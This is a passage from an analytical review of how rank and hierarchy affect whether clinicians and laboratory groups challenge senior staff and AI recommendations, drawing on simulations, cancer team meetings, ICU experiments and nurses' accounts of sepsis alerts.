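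Many residents also decided that the outcome was no longer their responsibility. Several of Garber's residents felt they had done their duty once they passed on the information, because the supervisor had taken on the decision. After the Jehovah's Witness simulation, one resident who had connected the bag of blood and hung it on the drip did not think he had given it, because someone else had made the decision. Nurses who had defied doctors' orders felt more personally responsible than those who had not, according to JoVE's description of work by Krackow and Blass (1995). A review panel may encourage its other members to feel less responsible if the senior member signs for everyone.

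Trainees also tend to face no consequences for staying silent, because consultants are usually right and silence usually does no harm. As a result, trainees get little practice at objecting when an objection is needed. An accurate AI system could have the same effect on reviewers. If 98 outputs in 100 are right, a junior reviewer who never objects will appear to have good judgment for a long time.

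Some of the residents who wanted to press their case would first have called in the charge nurse, the senior nurse on the unit, for support, but the simulation did not include one. They thought the supervisor would take two people more seriously than one, and one resident said a nurse's agreement would also settle his or her own doubts. Support from colleagues is a plausible explanation for some of the refusals in Rank and Jacobson's study, where nurses could talk to one another, but nobody has tested it there.

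Doctors of high standing can stay silent too. In *Speaking up*, Srivastava (2013) recounts how two physicians discovered after a patient's death that each had doubted he was fit for surgery but had not said so. Asking each physician for a view before discussing the case would have exposed both doubts, but asking whether anyone objected might not have. A review panel could fail in the same way if each member reads the others' silence as approval.

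### Seniors who expect to hear about their mistakes

The obstetricians in Pack and colleagues' study thought they were approachable. The researchers asked 13 of them to make five deliberate mistakes in a simulated delivery with midwives, nurses, residents and family doctors who did not know about the plan. The obstetrician came late to an urgent call, misjudged the baby's position, skipped safety steps before a forceps delivery, asked for a drug that was unsafe because the patient had asthma, and left during the crisis. The researchers told the obstetricians to behave as if they were having a bad night, but not to bully anyone.

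The obstetricians expected colleagues to stop them, but the teams often went along. One was struck by "how easy it is to railroad people". Another wondered whether a resident had stayed silent out of fear of disagreeing. The researchers used the recordings to prompt discussion and did not count how many of the mistakes went unchallenged. The study does show how the obstetricians came to misjudge their teams. Many had thought that being approachable meant being civil and not punishing questions, but their juniors wanted more positive signs, such as a consultant who spends time on the unit, explains a decision while making it, and talks openly about mistakes afterwards.

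When a junior says nothing, the consultant has little chance of discovering alone whether the junior has no doubts or is afraid to voice them. Even if the patient does badly, the consultant may never learn that somebody expected it.

Questionnaires may also miss the problem. *Exploring psychological safety in healthcare teams to inform the development of interventions* describes one team whose survey answers indicated that members felt safe. In interviews, they credited an open and inclusive leader. But the observer saw people defuse tense moments with jokes and suspected that some were holding back, and the leader thought there would be more participation in meetings without certain members. Safety in this team seemed to depend on who was in the room, which an average survey score would not show.

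Leaders can change how much rank matters. According to *Contextualizing the tone of the operating room in practice*, low status is less strongly associated with low psychological safety when staff see their leaders as inclusive. Listeners need to feel safe too. *I like what you are saying, but only if i feel safe* reports that psychological safety affects how far healthcare staff regard a colleague's speaking up as a contribution to the team. It also cites research finding that dissent in top management teams led to innovation only if members felt safe. Review panels whose members feel unsafe may therefore fail to make use of the few objections they hear.

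### Cancer meetings

Multidisciplinary cancer meetings are the clinical setting closest to a review panel. In the UK, surgeons, oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and specialist nurses typically meet every week to recommend treatment for a list of patients. Each profession brings different information, and one member chairs.

Soukup, Petrides and colleagues (2016), in *The anatomy of clinical decision-making in multidisciplinary cancer meetings*, analysed 1,045 case discussions by four London teams. Trained observers rated the team's information about the patient and each profession's contribution, and noted whether the team reached a treatment decision. Teams were more likely to reach one when they had fuller information and more input from the different professions. Surgeons chaired the meetings, and when surgeons contributed more to a case as surgeons, the chair tended to contribute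 slightly less to running the discussion (a correlation of −0.19).

The researchers suggest that a senior chair may also inhibit other members, but they did not measure the authority gradient or check whether the decisions were right. Reaching a decision is useful for a patient waiting for treatment, but it is a poor sign of healthy dissent, because a team will also reach decisions very reliably if all its doubters keep quiet.

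Members of this research group later filmed 30 meetings of three teams and examined 24 discussions in detail. *Degrees of Multidisciplinarity Underpinning Care Planning for Patients with Cancer* (Soukup, Murtagh and colleagues, 2021) reports that all five professions contributed to only 8% of those discussions, although under UK guidelines all five should contribute to every case. In just over half of the discussions, only two or three professions contributed. In another 8%, nobody announced a final decision to the whole team, which would make it hard for a dissenter to know what to object to.

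Soukup, Lamb and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of communication styles underpinning clinical decision-making in cancer multidisciplinary team meetings*, measured who spoke. Rank alone cannot explain the differences between their figures for two of the teams.

| Profession | Share of speaking, breast cancer team | Share of speaking, colorectal cancer team |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 39% | 63% |
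| Oncologists | 28% | 1% |
| Radiologists | 16% | 15% |
| Pathologists | 13% | 5% |
| Specialist nurses | 4% | 15% |
| Coordinator | 0.3% | 1% |

Surgeons spoke most in both teams. Nurses made up a third of each team but spoke far less than a third of the time, which fits the idea that rank restricts who contributes. However, oncologists, who are senior doctors, did 28% of the speaking in one team and 1% in the other. In the colorectal team, the oncologist and the pathologist had to join remotely from another hospital. Joining remotely may have limited their contributions more than low rank would have, and panels that meet with some members in the room and others on video risk the same problem.

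In *Exploring non-physician care professionals' roles in cancer multidisciplinary team meetings*, nurses, social workers and psychologists described other, equally mundane obstacles: sitting at the edge of the room, having no agreed role and running out of time. They also found it hard to raise a patient's circumstances when the discussion centred on medical matters. A nurse might know that a patient could not cope with the proposed treatment but never get a chance to say so. The breast team in the filmed meetings spent an average of under two and a half minutes per patient.

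Speaking time is only a rough guide to influence, because a single sentence can settle a case. In one of the filmed discussions, a specialist nurse's contribution changed the decision. Nurses who said nothing may have agreed with the plan. To tell agreement from unspoken disagreement, the researchers would have needed each member's private opinion before the discussion.

There is less evidence on whether teams act on what lower-ranking members say. *The role and synergistic mechanisms of clinical nurse specialists*, a 2026 review of cancer teams in China, cites surveys in which 52 of 79 healthcare institutions left specialist nurses out of their core teams. Teams adopted nurses' opinions at 23% of the rate for physicians' opinions. This comparison does not account for whose opinions were right, or for the different subjects on which nurses and physicians give opinions.

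### From the bedside to an AI review panel

Deference is easier to justify in an emergency than in a scheduled review. In *What Is Teamwork*, a survey of a Canadian neonatal resuscitation team, 91.5% of respondents thought the team had a hierarchy and 55% thought having one was important. When a newborn is not breathing, the delay caused by a debate may harm the baby. A panel that reviews an AI output in advance usually has time to pause, so raising a doubt that turns out to be mistaken does less harm. But the cancer meetings suggest that scheduling a review does not by itself produce wider discussion, especially when the list is long.

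The source of the error matters too. In the simulations, objecting to the order meant telling a senior doctor they were wrong. If the consultant has not yet commented on an AI's dose, the newest doctor can question it without contradicting anyone of higher rank, so the rates of silence in the simulations probably overstate the problem. Once the consultant has approved the dose, the newest doctor is in much the same position as the residents in the simulations. None of these experiments included a machine whose output agreed with the senior doctor, so they do not measure how much the AI's agreement would add to the consultant's authority.

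The staged errors were also unusually clear. For example, a patient had refused blood, or a label gave half the dose the doctor had ordered. Many AI errors are subtler, and a reviewer may have only a suspicion that something is wrong. Since Garber's residents doubted themselves over a tracing that called for urgent surgery, junior reviewers with weaker evidence would probably doubt themselves more.

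Violato's figure makes little difference to the three-reviewer example. If the two juniors spoke up 64% of the time instead of 50%, and colleagues still heeded half of their objections, the panel would override 66% of wrong outputs instead of 63%. *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017) found that training can strengthen anaesthesia residents' challenges, at least in simulation.

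The wrong-order experiments also don't measure mistaken objections. The senior was always wrong, so a trainee who objected to every order would have earned a perfect score. Most of the outputs that reach a review panel may be right. A reviewer who objected to all of them would be a nuisance, and a panel that gave way easily would override correct outputs. In Sydor and colleagues' experiment, final-year residents challenged a bad order more strongly than second-years did. Testing whether they were also better at leaving good orders alone would require a second set of scenarios in which the consultant is right.

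## Clinical teams working with an AI system

In the wrong-order simulations, the senior was always wrong and nobody used an AI system. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) instead gave physicians both safe and unsafe advice and presented all of it as coming from an AI system. Because some of the advice was safe, their results cover needless overrides as well as missed errors.

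### Thirty-eight physicians and a scripted nurse

Thirty-eight intensive-care physicians each saw six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. For each patient, the physician examined a mannequin, read the chart and chose hourly doses of fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed the AI's doses with four kinds of explanation, and the physician chose again. Both times, the researchers asked whether the physician wanted help from a senior colleague, or a second opinion if the physician was senior. They also asked whether the physician would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. This last question comes closest to measuring an override, because a physician can prefer another dose without thinking the AI's dose is dangerous.

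The researchers wrote the advice themselves. Each physician received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, for a total of 228 trials, 76 of them unsafe. The unsafe doses were far too high or too low. One was a dramatic increase in noradrenaline for a patient who had infected, leaking heart valves and already raised blood pressure.

Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The 92% reported in the paper's abstract also counts physicians who did not stop the dose but asked for a senior opinion. The researchers reason that a senior would most likely have rejected it. No senior gave an opinion, but the assumption makes little difference, because the total would still be just over 90% if seniors had caught 83% of these cases. It matters more that physicians could ask for help just by saying yes to a researcher, whereas on a night shift they might have to wake a consultant.

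Physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, or about 44 of 152. A third of the recommendations in the experiment were unsafe, and roughly four in ten of those that physicians stopped were therefore safe. The share of stopped recommendations that were safe would rise if unsafe ones were rarer, as in the earlier example of a more accurate AI system.

Some of those stops were probably reasonable. Nobody knows the best dose for a given patient with sepsis, and the physicians' own first choices varied widely even though they all had the same information. The researchers had also told them that nobody had yet tested the system on new patients as they arrived, which would make a careful doctor wary.

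Juniors, those with less than five years as physicians in intensive care, stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and seniors stopped 83%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Juniors were clearly more likely to ask for help, seeking a second opinion in 70% of trials compared with 28% for seniors. Counting those requests, juniors stopped or escalated 94% of unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%.

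Inexperience therefore did little harm, as long as someone was available to help. On a review panel, the person a junior would normally ask may be the consultant who has just approved the AI's dose. The junior would then be asking the consultant to reconsider, which is much closer to the objections that trainees struggled to make in the human-only simulations.

The unsafe advice prompted some of the requests for help. Physicians wanted help in 40% of trials before they saw the AI's doses and in 57% after seeing unsafe ones. Many seem to have recognised that something was wrong, though they may not have looked for the reason. Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the physicians. They looked at the AI screen more when its advice was unsafe, but did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the patient. They may have remembered the chart, since they had just read it.

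*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that the AI's explanations did not clearly attract extra attention from the same 19 physicians either, though the sample was too small to rule out a real difference. Physicians' ratings of how useful each explanation was were unrelated to how much they had looked at it, so a hospital shouldn't rely on such ratings to decide whether explanations help staff catch errors. A dissenter on a panel needs a reason that will persuade others, and a feeling that the number looks wrong may not be enough.

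In one of the two unsafe scenarios, a researcher playing the bedside nurse then tried up to three times, following a script, to change the physician's decision to stop or accept the AI's doses. Thirty-six of the 38 physicians kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, had first decided to stop the unsafe doses but then accepted them.

Two persuaded physicians are too few to support much of a conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the share persuaded runs from under 1% to about 18%. Juniors made up a little under half of the group, so even if rank made no difference, both persuaded physicians would be junior about one time in five.

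Physicians accepted 17% of unsafe recommendations overall. If they did so at the same rate in the scenarios with the nurse's challenge, about six of them heard a nurse correctly argue against a dangerous dose, and none changed their mind. In these cases the lower-ranking dissenter was right, but six is a very small number. Even if such a nurse succeeded 30% of the time, six attempts would all fail about 12% of the time.

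The experiment does not show what happens when a senior backs the AI. The pressure came from a nurse, who does not outrank a physician or write their references. The physician had also already announced a decision, and people may defend a decision they have stated. If a consultant approved the AI's dose before a junior had spoken, the junior would face pressure from a superior and have no stated decision to defend, so two in 38 is probably too low an estimate of how often juniors would give way. The experiment also can't show whether the AI's support made the nurse more persuasive, because it had no condition in which the nurse argued for the same dose without an AI recommendation.

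Other features of the design probably made unsafe advice easier to stop than it would be on a ward. The doses were extreme, the physicians were not under time pressure, and the question about stopping the AI was hypothetical. The researchers acknowledge that their cautious definition of an unsafe dose could have inflated the stopping rate.

### Forty-five teams and an automated ventilator

Festor's physicians decided alone, with an actor beside them, whereas Bienefeld and colleagues filmed real teams. They randomly assigned 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses at a Swiss teaching hospital to 45 teams of four and asked each team to diagnose and treat a simulated patient with a heart attack, a chest injury or septic shock. The AI was a ventilator that continuously adjusts a patient's breathing support using measurements such as oxygen levels and lung mechanics. Every participant had worked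 with it for at least six months.

Trained coders logged 9,850 events, and the researchers calculated how often each kind of event directly followed each other kind, compared with chance. They expressed each result as a *z*-value, where above 1.96 means the sequence was significantly more common than expected and below −1.96 means it was significantly less common. They compared the 22 teams above the median for clinical performance with the other 23.

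| Sequence of events | Higher-performing teams | Lower-performing teams |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting the AI, then speaking up | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Consulting a colleague, then speaking up | −2.06 | −1.92 |
| Consulting the AI, then proposing a diagnosis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Consulting a colleague, then proposing a diagnosis | −2.68 | −3.03 |

In the better teams, people were unusually likely to contradict someone just after consulting the ventilator. In both the better and weaker teams, people were less likely than chance to contradict someone after consulting a colleague, although in the weaker teams this result fell just short of statistical significance.

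"Speaking up" here meant contradicting what other people were saying or doing, often with the help of the ventilator's data. In the researchers' example, a clinician rejects a colleague's suspicion that fluid is compressing the patient's heart, pointing to the low breath volumes on the ventilator and adding that the right lung does not sound clear. The clinician is correcting a colleague with the AI's help, not overriding the AI. The experiment therefore shows how an AI system can help a dissenter who agrees with it, but not whether the same teams would have challenged the ventilator if it had been wrong.

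It is also unclear whether the ventilator made anyone more willing to speak up. The better teams did not speak up significantly more often overall, at 5.7 times per 20 minutes against 4.7. The weaker teams consulted the ventilator at least as often, so they did not lack access to its data. Perhaps the better teams knew more medicine. A clinician who understands what a low breath volume implies will learn more from the screen, contradict a wrong diagnosis sooner and treat the patient better, even if the ventilator doesn't make them more willing to speak up.

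The negative figures for consulting a colleague may partly arise because the analysis considered only the next logged event. Someone who has asked a colleague when the patient's heart rate fell may well have another question before they are ready to disagree with anyone. The hypotheses also compared the ventilator with colleagues, not with an ordinary heart monitor, and the benefit has little to do with AI if any screen with relevant numbers would help people object.

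The statistics also warrant some caution. Splitting teams at the median can put two nearly identical teams in different groups, and pooling events across teams means a few talkative teams can contribute much of the result. The study was observational, as the researchers acknowledge, so it can't establish that consulting the AI caused anyone to speak.

The published sequences pool nurses, residents and attending physicians, which is the largest gap in the evidence on rank. The people who spoke up after consulting the ventilator may have been mostly senior doctors, who needed the least help to do so. Bienefeld and colleagues also warn that people might "hide behind the technology". A team that grows used to objections backed by what a screen shows might take less notice of a nurse whose only evidence is that the patient looks worse than an hour ago.

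### Nurses' accounts of alerts and override rules

Neither simulation included hospital rules about who may override an AI output. Nurses who work under such rules have described them to reporters, unions and researchers.

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, a February 2026 report by Hilke Schellmann, opens with Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada. Some years earlier, an elderly woman came to the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her failing kidneys could not clear the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, which raised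 her blood pressure without adding fluid.

Hart noticed the danger, trusted his own judgement and spoke up clearly, but his objection did not persuade the charge nurse. It succeeded because he would have had to give the fluids himself and because a doctor happened to be within earshot. The AI alert supported the charge nurse's instruction but was hardly a separate opinion, since it had prompted that instruction. The hospital said it could not comment on a specific case and that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement.

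Other hospitals reserve the authority to override for doctors. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report from June 2023, describes a sepsis alert for one of Melissa Beebe's patients at UC Davis Medical Center in California. Beebe, a cancer nurse, was sure the alert was wrong because the algorithm had not allowed for the patient's leukaemia. By her account, hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol for any patient the system flagged, unless a doctor approved an exception.

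There is a reasonable case for such a rule. Untreated sepsis kills, and a nurse who wrongly dismisses an alert may delay treatment by hours. Like arbitration, requiring a doctor's approval means that someone else looks before the team departs from the protocol. But it also makes the AI's output the default. A nurse who agrees with the alert can act at once, while one who disagrees has to find and persuade a doctor, who may know less about the patient. If the doctor is busy, the protocol goes ahead even though nobody has judged that it should.

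Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, described to Scientific American a milder rule that requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team. Mitchell estimates that about half are false alarms and says that checking them takes nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser Permanente replied that it tests its systems rigorously and that decisions remain with care teams. Both statements could be true, since a nurse may be free to reject an alert but still have to spend time checking it.

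A survey by National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, gives some idea of how often nurses are unable to change AI outputs. It received more than 2,300 responses from members between January and March 2024. Among nurses at facilities that score patients' risks or likely outcomes, 40% said they could not modify the scores to reflect their own judgement. Where devices used images or sound to produce assessments such as pain scores, 29% said they could not change the assessments. A nurse who cannot change a score might still treat the patient differently from what it suggests, but colleagues who see only the record would then see only the AI's view.

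In the same survey, half of the respondents said their employers used algorithms to rate how ill patients were and how much nursing they would need, and 69% of that half said the ratings did not match their own assessments. The figure doesn't show whether the nurses' assessments or the ratings were right. Nurses may see needs that the record leaves out, as the union argues, but they may also have an interest in ratings that bring more staff to the ward.

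The newest account, Wells and Park's *AI Comes for Nursing* (November 2026), is from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, and draws on focus groups with nurses. Wells and Park write that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error. Uncertainty about blame could keep nurses from objecting to an alert, because only a nurse who followed the alert can point to the protocol if the decision turns out to be wrong.

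These sources overlap, so counting each publication as independent evidence would count some of the same testimony twice. For the claim about responsibility, Wells and Park cite the union's survey and the Scientific American article. Beebe, the nurse whose patient had leukaemia, is also a union representative. She appears in the Scientific American article too, where she says that leaders treated nurses who questioned a wearable monitor as resistant to technology. UC Davis Health ended its pilot of the monitor after about a year because the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring, so the nurses' doubts had some basis.

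The accounts also can't show how often any of this happens, or how often the nurse is right. Nurses are unlikely to call a journalist about an alert they doubted, followed anyway and found to be correct. Nobody knows what would have happened to Hart's patient if she had received the fluids, though the physician's choice of another treatment suggests that Hart's concern was sound. The union was campaigning for an immediate pause on AI in health care when it published its survey, and members who felt strongly may have been more likely to answer. The accounts are good evidence that such rules and arguments exist, and a simulation could test details from them, such as who has to find a doctor.

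Stanford Medicine (2024) describes a model that alerts the care team when a patient may be getting worse. The alert is meant to start a conversation between nurse and physician that might not otherwise happen, so the nurse does not have to begin by defying a protocol. A union can also bargain over who makes the final decision. Lucia Hwang, the editor of the magazine *National Nurse*, reports on contract language that lets a registered nurse overrule the software's rating of how much care a patient needs. As a nurse quoted there recognises, members still have to enforce that right on the ward, where they may have to insist on it to a manager who has the software's rating.

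### Grounds to object and grounds to dismiss

In the ventilator study, clinicians used the AI's data to contradict their colleagues. In Hart's emergency department study, a more senior nurse used the AI's alert to dismiss a colleague's objection. The nurse in Festor's study could also point to an AI recommendation, and two junior physicians gave up correct decisions. An AI system can therefore strengthen either side of a disagreement, and its effect on a junior clinician depends heavily on which side it supports.

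The earlier inequality for speaking up suggests how much this could matter. In that example, an AI system that was right 80% of the time agreed with a senior who seemed to have judged independently. The junior stayed silent because speaking was worth 10 and carried a penalty of 15. If the AI agrees with the junior instead, the chance that the senior is wrong rises from 20% to 80%. Speaking is then worth 40, which exceeds the penalty, so the junior speaks, even though the private doubt is the same in both cases.

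The AI's influence on whether juniors speak up usually helps the panel, because the AI is usually right. But in one disagreement in five, its output encourages a junior who is mistaken or silences one who has seen a real error. The second mistake is harder to discover because nobody hears the objection. The numbers also leave out any effect on the listeners. If colleagues take a junior more seriously when the AI agrees, the gap between juniors it supports and juniors it contradicts widens.

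How much help a junior gets also depends on whether the system supplies evidence or only a verdict. In an interview by Hagland (2026), *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, describes a patient whose heart rate climbs over six hours from 87 to 92, 107 and then 125. A model can connect the rise with a mild fever, a nurse's note about vomiting and an old wound infection that the patient forgot to mention. No single item would alarm a busy doctor, but a nurse could read the whole list over the phone, and the doctor could check each item.

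When an alert comes without an explanation, the nurse has to build the case to the doctor alone. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* describes nurses who worked with a sepsis system that did not explain its warnings. Before they called a doctor about an alert, they gathered more information to "arm" themselves for the conversation. One doctor advised coworkers to trust the system because it was probably smarter than clinicians. Disputing an alert with that doctor would have been harder than agreeing with one, because a nurse who didn't know what the alert was based on could not show that the system had missed something.

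Evidence can fail to help for other reasons. Hart had a specific, visible fact to support him, but the charge nurse still preferred the alert. The physicians in Festor's study had four explanations on the screen and did not clearly give them more attention when the advice was dangerous. An explanation helps a dissenter only if someone reads it and the rules allow it to change what happens next.

Neither simulation varied whom the AI supported. To measure that effect, researchers could show juniors the same wrong dose recommendation from an AI and randomly vary whether a senior approves it, opposes it or says nothing. They would also need to include correct recommendations, and to repeat the experiment without the AI to separate its influence from the senior's. They would have to score the override decisions separately from teamwork, because a team could communicate well and still agree on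 the wrong dose. Shaikh and Eppich (2026) point out in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* that the established checklists for rating teamwork in simulations do not capture the quality of override decisions.

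## Laboratory groups advised by AI

The clinical simulations put doctors and nurses together with an AI system, but none compared how teams and individuals respond to bad advice. Laboratory experiments have made that comparison, with conflicting results. Much of the research on "human-AI teams" pairs one person with a machine, so it can show how readily people trust an AI but not whether a colleague's doubt changes anybody's mind. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of this research, counted 27 studies of that kind and 23 in which several people worked as peers.

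### Two-person flight crews

In *Automation bias and errors*, which predates modern AI, Skitka and colleagues (2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone in a flight simulation. They counted omission errors, where people miss a problem because the automated aid fails to flag it, and commission errors, where people follow an automated instruction that other instruments contradict. Crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone.

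A companion experiment in Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, shows how common these errors can be. Students flew simulated flights alone, using a joystick to track a target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that indicated when and how to respond. It failed to flag six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. Although the researchers had told these students that the aid was fallible and the gauges were always accurate, the students missed an average of 2.4 of the six unflagged events, compared with 0.2 for students without the aid. They also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions. The aid was still useful overall, raising correct responses from about 84 to 89 out of 100 events.

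If two such students had checked the gauges independently, and either could have stopped a wrong action, the pair would have obeyed about 43% of wrong instructions instead of 65%. The crews in the 2000 paper did not show this benefit. Perhaps both members were watching the aid, or each counted on the other to watch the gauges. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, which makes sense if the training helps people question an instruction more than it helps them notice when the aid has missed something.

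### Groups predicting reoffending

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked online workers in the United States to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants saw a short profile of each defendant and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment algorithm that several states have used. Ninety-three people decided alone. Another 233 worked in 92 groups, which discussed each case in a text chat and could not move on until every member had chosen the same answer. Participants earned 40 cents for each correct answer.

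| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 60% | 73% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Decisions that were correct | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the AI more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The difference in accuracy between groups and individuals could easily be due to chance. The AI, COMPAS, was right on only 56.7% of the 30 cases in the experiment, so groups lost most of what they gained from following its right predictions by also following its wrong ones. Neither individuals nor groups were good at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Individuals followed right predictions 10 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and groups followed them 8 points more often.

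Individuals were 14 points less accurate for Black defendants than for white ones, while the gap for groups was about 2 points. Discussion may therefore have helped in a way that overall accuracy does not show.

The comparison between individuals and groups was not fully random. Twenty-two of the 93 individuals had been assigned to groups but could not find partners in time. Others dropped out of their groups or were removed for inactivity, which left 43 of the 92 groups with only two members. Individuals and group members had performed similarly on practice cases, so these changes probably don't explain the main result.

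The number of pairs may matter more. Suppose that each group member leans towards the AI's answer as often as a person working alone does, that groups of three take a majority vote, and that pairs go with the AI whenever their two members disagree. Pairs would then follow 78% of the AI's wrong predictions, and groups of three would follow 54%. With the experiment's mix of pairs and threes, groups would follow 65% of wrong predictions and 77% of right ones, close to the 68% and 76% that Chiang and colleagues observed.

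The calculation shows that groups could rely on an AI much more than individuals do just by habitually letting it settle disagreements, even if no member trusted it more or deferred to anyone. It assumes that members' opinions are independent, and it doesn't prove that the groups decided this way. Separate results for pairs and groups of three would help to test whether they did.

### The AI as supporter and tiebreaker

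The chat logs contain examples of that habit. In one discussion, a participant thought that a man who had stolen a car might reoffend, and another thought he would not. A third wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The first participant, who had been unsure all along, replied that they would go with what the others thought.

The consensus rule did not formally favour either answer, but using the AI as a tiebreaker makes its answer the default, so a dissenter has to persuade everyone. Doing this on a review panel would be even stranger, because the panel would be using an AI output to settle a dispute about that same output.

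Participants also cited the AI to support views they already held. One argued that a woman would not reoffend because she had stayed out of trouble for 42 years, and added, "Also the machine agrees." The participant may have got that view from the AI. Everyone had seen the same prediction, so citing it added no information, although it may have made those who disagreed feel outnumbered.

Some groups agreed with the AI before anyone had discussed the defendant, and some never mentioned it. Others weighed its reliability, and one participant recalled that it had been wrong on many practice cases.

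Dissent could also succeed quickly. In another group, the first message said that the defendant had one prior offence, the case could go either way, and the machine predicted reoffending. A second participant disagreed with the model because this was only the defendant's second offence and the first had been as a juvenile. The other two agreed at once. Chiang and colleagues suggest that groups accept the AI's answer when members have weak, conflicting opinions, and reject it when one member has a strong opinion against it. Groups were also more confident than individuals in correctly overriding the AI (4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.8), which fits this suggestion if groups override mainly when someone is sure, as they might.

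The chat analysis was exploratory, and its examples do not show how often groups used the AI in each way or whether doing so changed their decisions. The participants were also anonymous equals who used animal avatars as names and would never meet again. The person who objected to the model had no boss in the chat and did not risk losing a job reference. The same objection might have been harder to make on a panel with a consultant, who could have served as the tiebreaker instead of the AI.

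More diverse groups relied less on the AI but were not reliably more accurate. Chiang and colleagues identified 13 groups whose members had differed sharply in how a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge affected their earlier predictions. These groups matched the AI 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other 79 groups. When members know little about the right answer, disagreement gives them more reasons to override the AI but does not help them judge when to do so.

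### Groups solving logic puzzles

An experiment at the University of Milano-Bicocca found the opposite. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues gave 46 master's students 19 logic puzzles, each with four possible answers. Twenty-two students worked alone and the rest in groups of four. The "AI" was a mock chatbot with prepared answers and explanations. It was right on 13 puzzles, including the first nine, so that students would trust it before it made mistakes.

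Every student first spent a minute on each puzzle and answered it privately. Students working alone then saw the AI's answer and had two minutes to decide. Some groups also saw the AI's answer then and had two minutes to discuss it. The other groups talked for a minute and gave a first group answer, then saw the AI's answer and had another minute to give a final one.

Groups were less prone than individuals to automation bias, which the researchers defined as giving up a right answer after wrong advice. Groups that saw the AI's answer before talking finished with 79% of puzzles right, and groups that talked first finished with 75%. Individuals got 69% right, almost the same as the AI's 68%. Neither kind of group beat the AI by a statistically significant margin.

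In the groups that talked first, the final minute with the AI's answer removed about twice as many errors as the first discussion did. A vote weighted by members' confidence in their private answers would have produced 38 errors. Discussion cut these to 32, and the final minute cut them to 19, either because of the AI's advice or because of the extra time. These figures count against the paper's conclusion that discussion with peers appears to be the most powerful aid to performance.

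Groups that talked first were also more likely to keep an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Committing to an answer before seeing advice could plausibly make groups keep wrong answers, but there were too few groups to be confident that it did. The paper mentions six teams, although its statistics imply seven, with three seeing the AI's answer first and four talking first. One unusually good puzzle solver could have changed the results for either arrangement. Groups that talked first also had half as long to consider the AI's answer.

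### What could explain the difference

The two experiments differ in so many ways that nobody can attribute the conflict between them to a single cause.

| | Chiang and colleagues | Natali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Predicting reoffending | Logic puzzles |
| Groups | Two or three strangers, in a text chat | Four students, in person |
| AI | COMPAS, 57% right on the cases used, no explanation | Scripted chatbot, 68% right, with explanations |
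| Order | AI's prediction first | Private answer first |
| Decision rule | Everyone must choose the same answer | One group answer, within a time limit |
| Over-reliance | Final answer matches a wrong prediction | A right first answer gives way after wrong advice |
| Result | Groups over-relied more | Groups over-relied less |

The most important difference is probably the task. A student who has solved a logic puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, but nobody can show that a particular defendant will stay out of trouble. In Chiang and colleagues' study, people judging the cases without the AI were right only 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss, so most dissenters in the chat had little to offer except another guess. But being able to prove an error is not enough if nobody checks for it. In the flight simulation, looking at the gauges would have settled any argument.

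Whether people answer before or after seeing the AI's output could matter too. The students had all committed to an answer privately before they saw the AI's, so each group had up to four opinions formed without it. The online groups may have had none. Herding models predict that groups without such independent opinions waste some of what their members know. However, the students who worked alone had also answered first, so order alone cannot explain why groups in Milan did better than individuals. Private answers may help most when people can compare them with those of others.

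The results also conflict partly because the two experiments measure over-reliance differently. If a group would have wrongly predicted reoffending without help and the AI makes the same mistake, the first experiment counts this as over-reliance. The second would not, since the group had no right answer to abandon. For groups in Milan that saw the AI's answer before talking, the "first answer" was a weighted average of private answers, which the group had never agreed on.

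All the AI systems in these experiments, and the chatbots in the team experiments below, were much weaker than those of late 2026, which affects whether extra reliance does harm. If groups and individuals followed right and wrong predictions as often as they did with COMPAS, but the AI was right 90% of the time, groups would be right 72% of the time and individuals 61%. With COMPAS, the extra reliance gained groups almost nothing. Groups would still accept more of the AI's errors, 68% compared with 53% for individuals, and both error figures would probably be higher because people would follow a better system more often. A stronger AI could also answer a dissenter's objection, whereas nobody in these two experiments had to argue with the AI.

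### When each member knows something different

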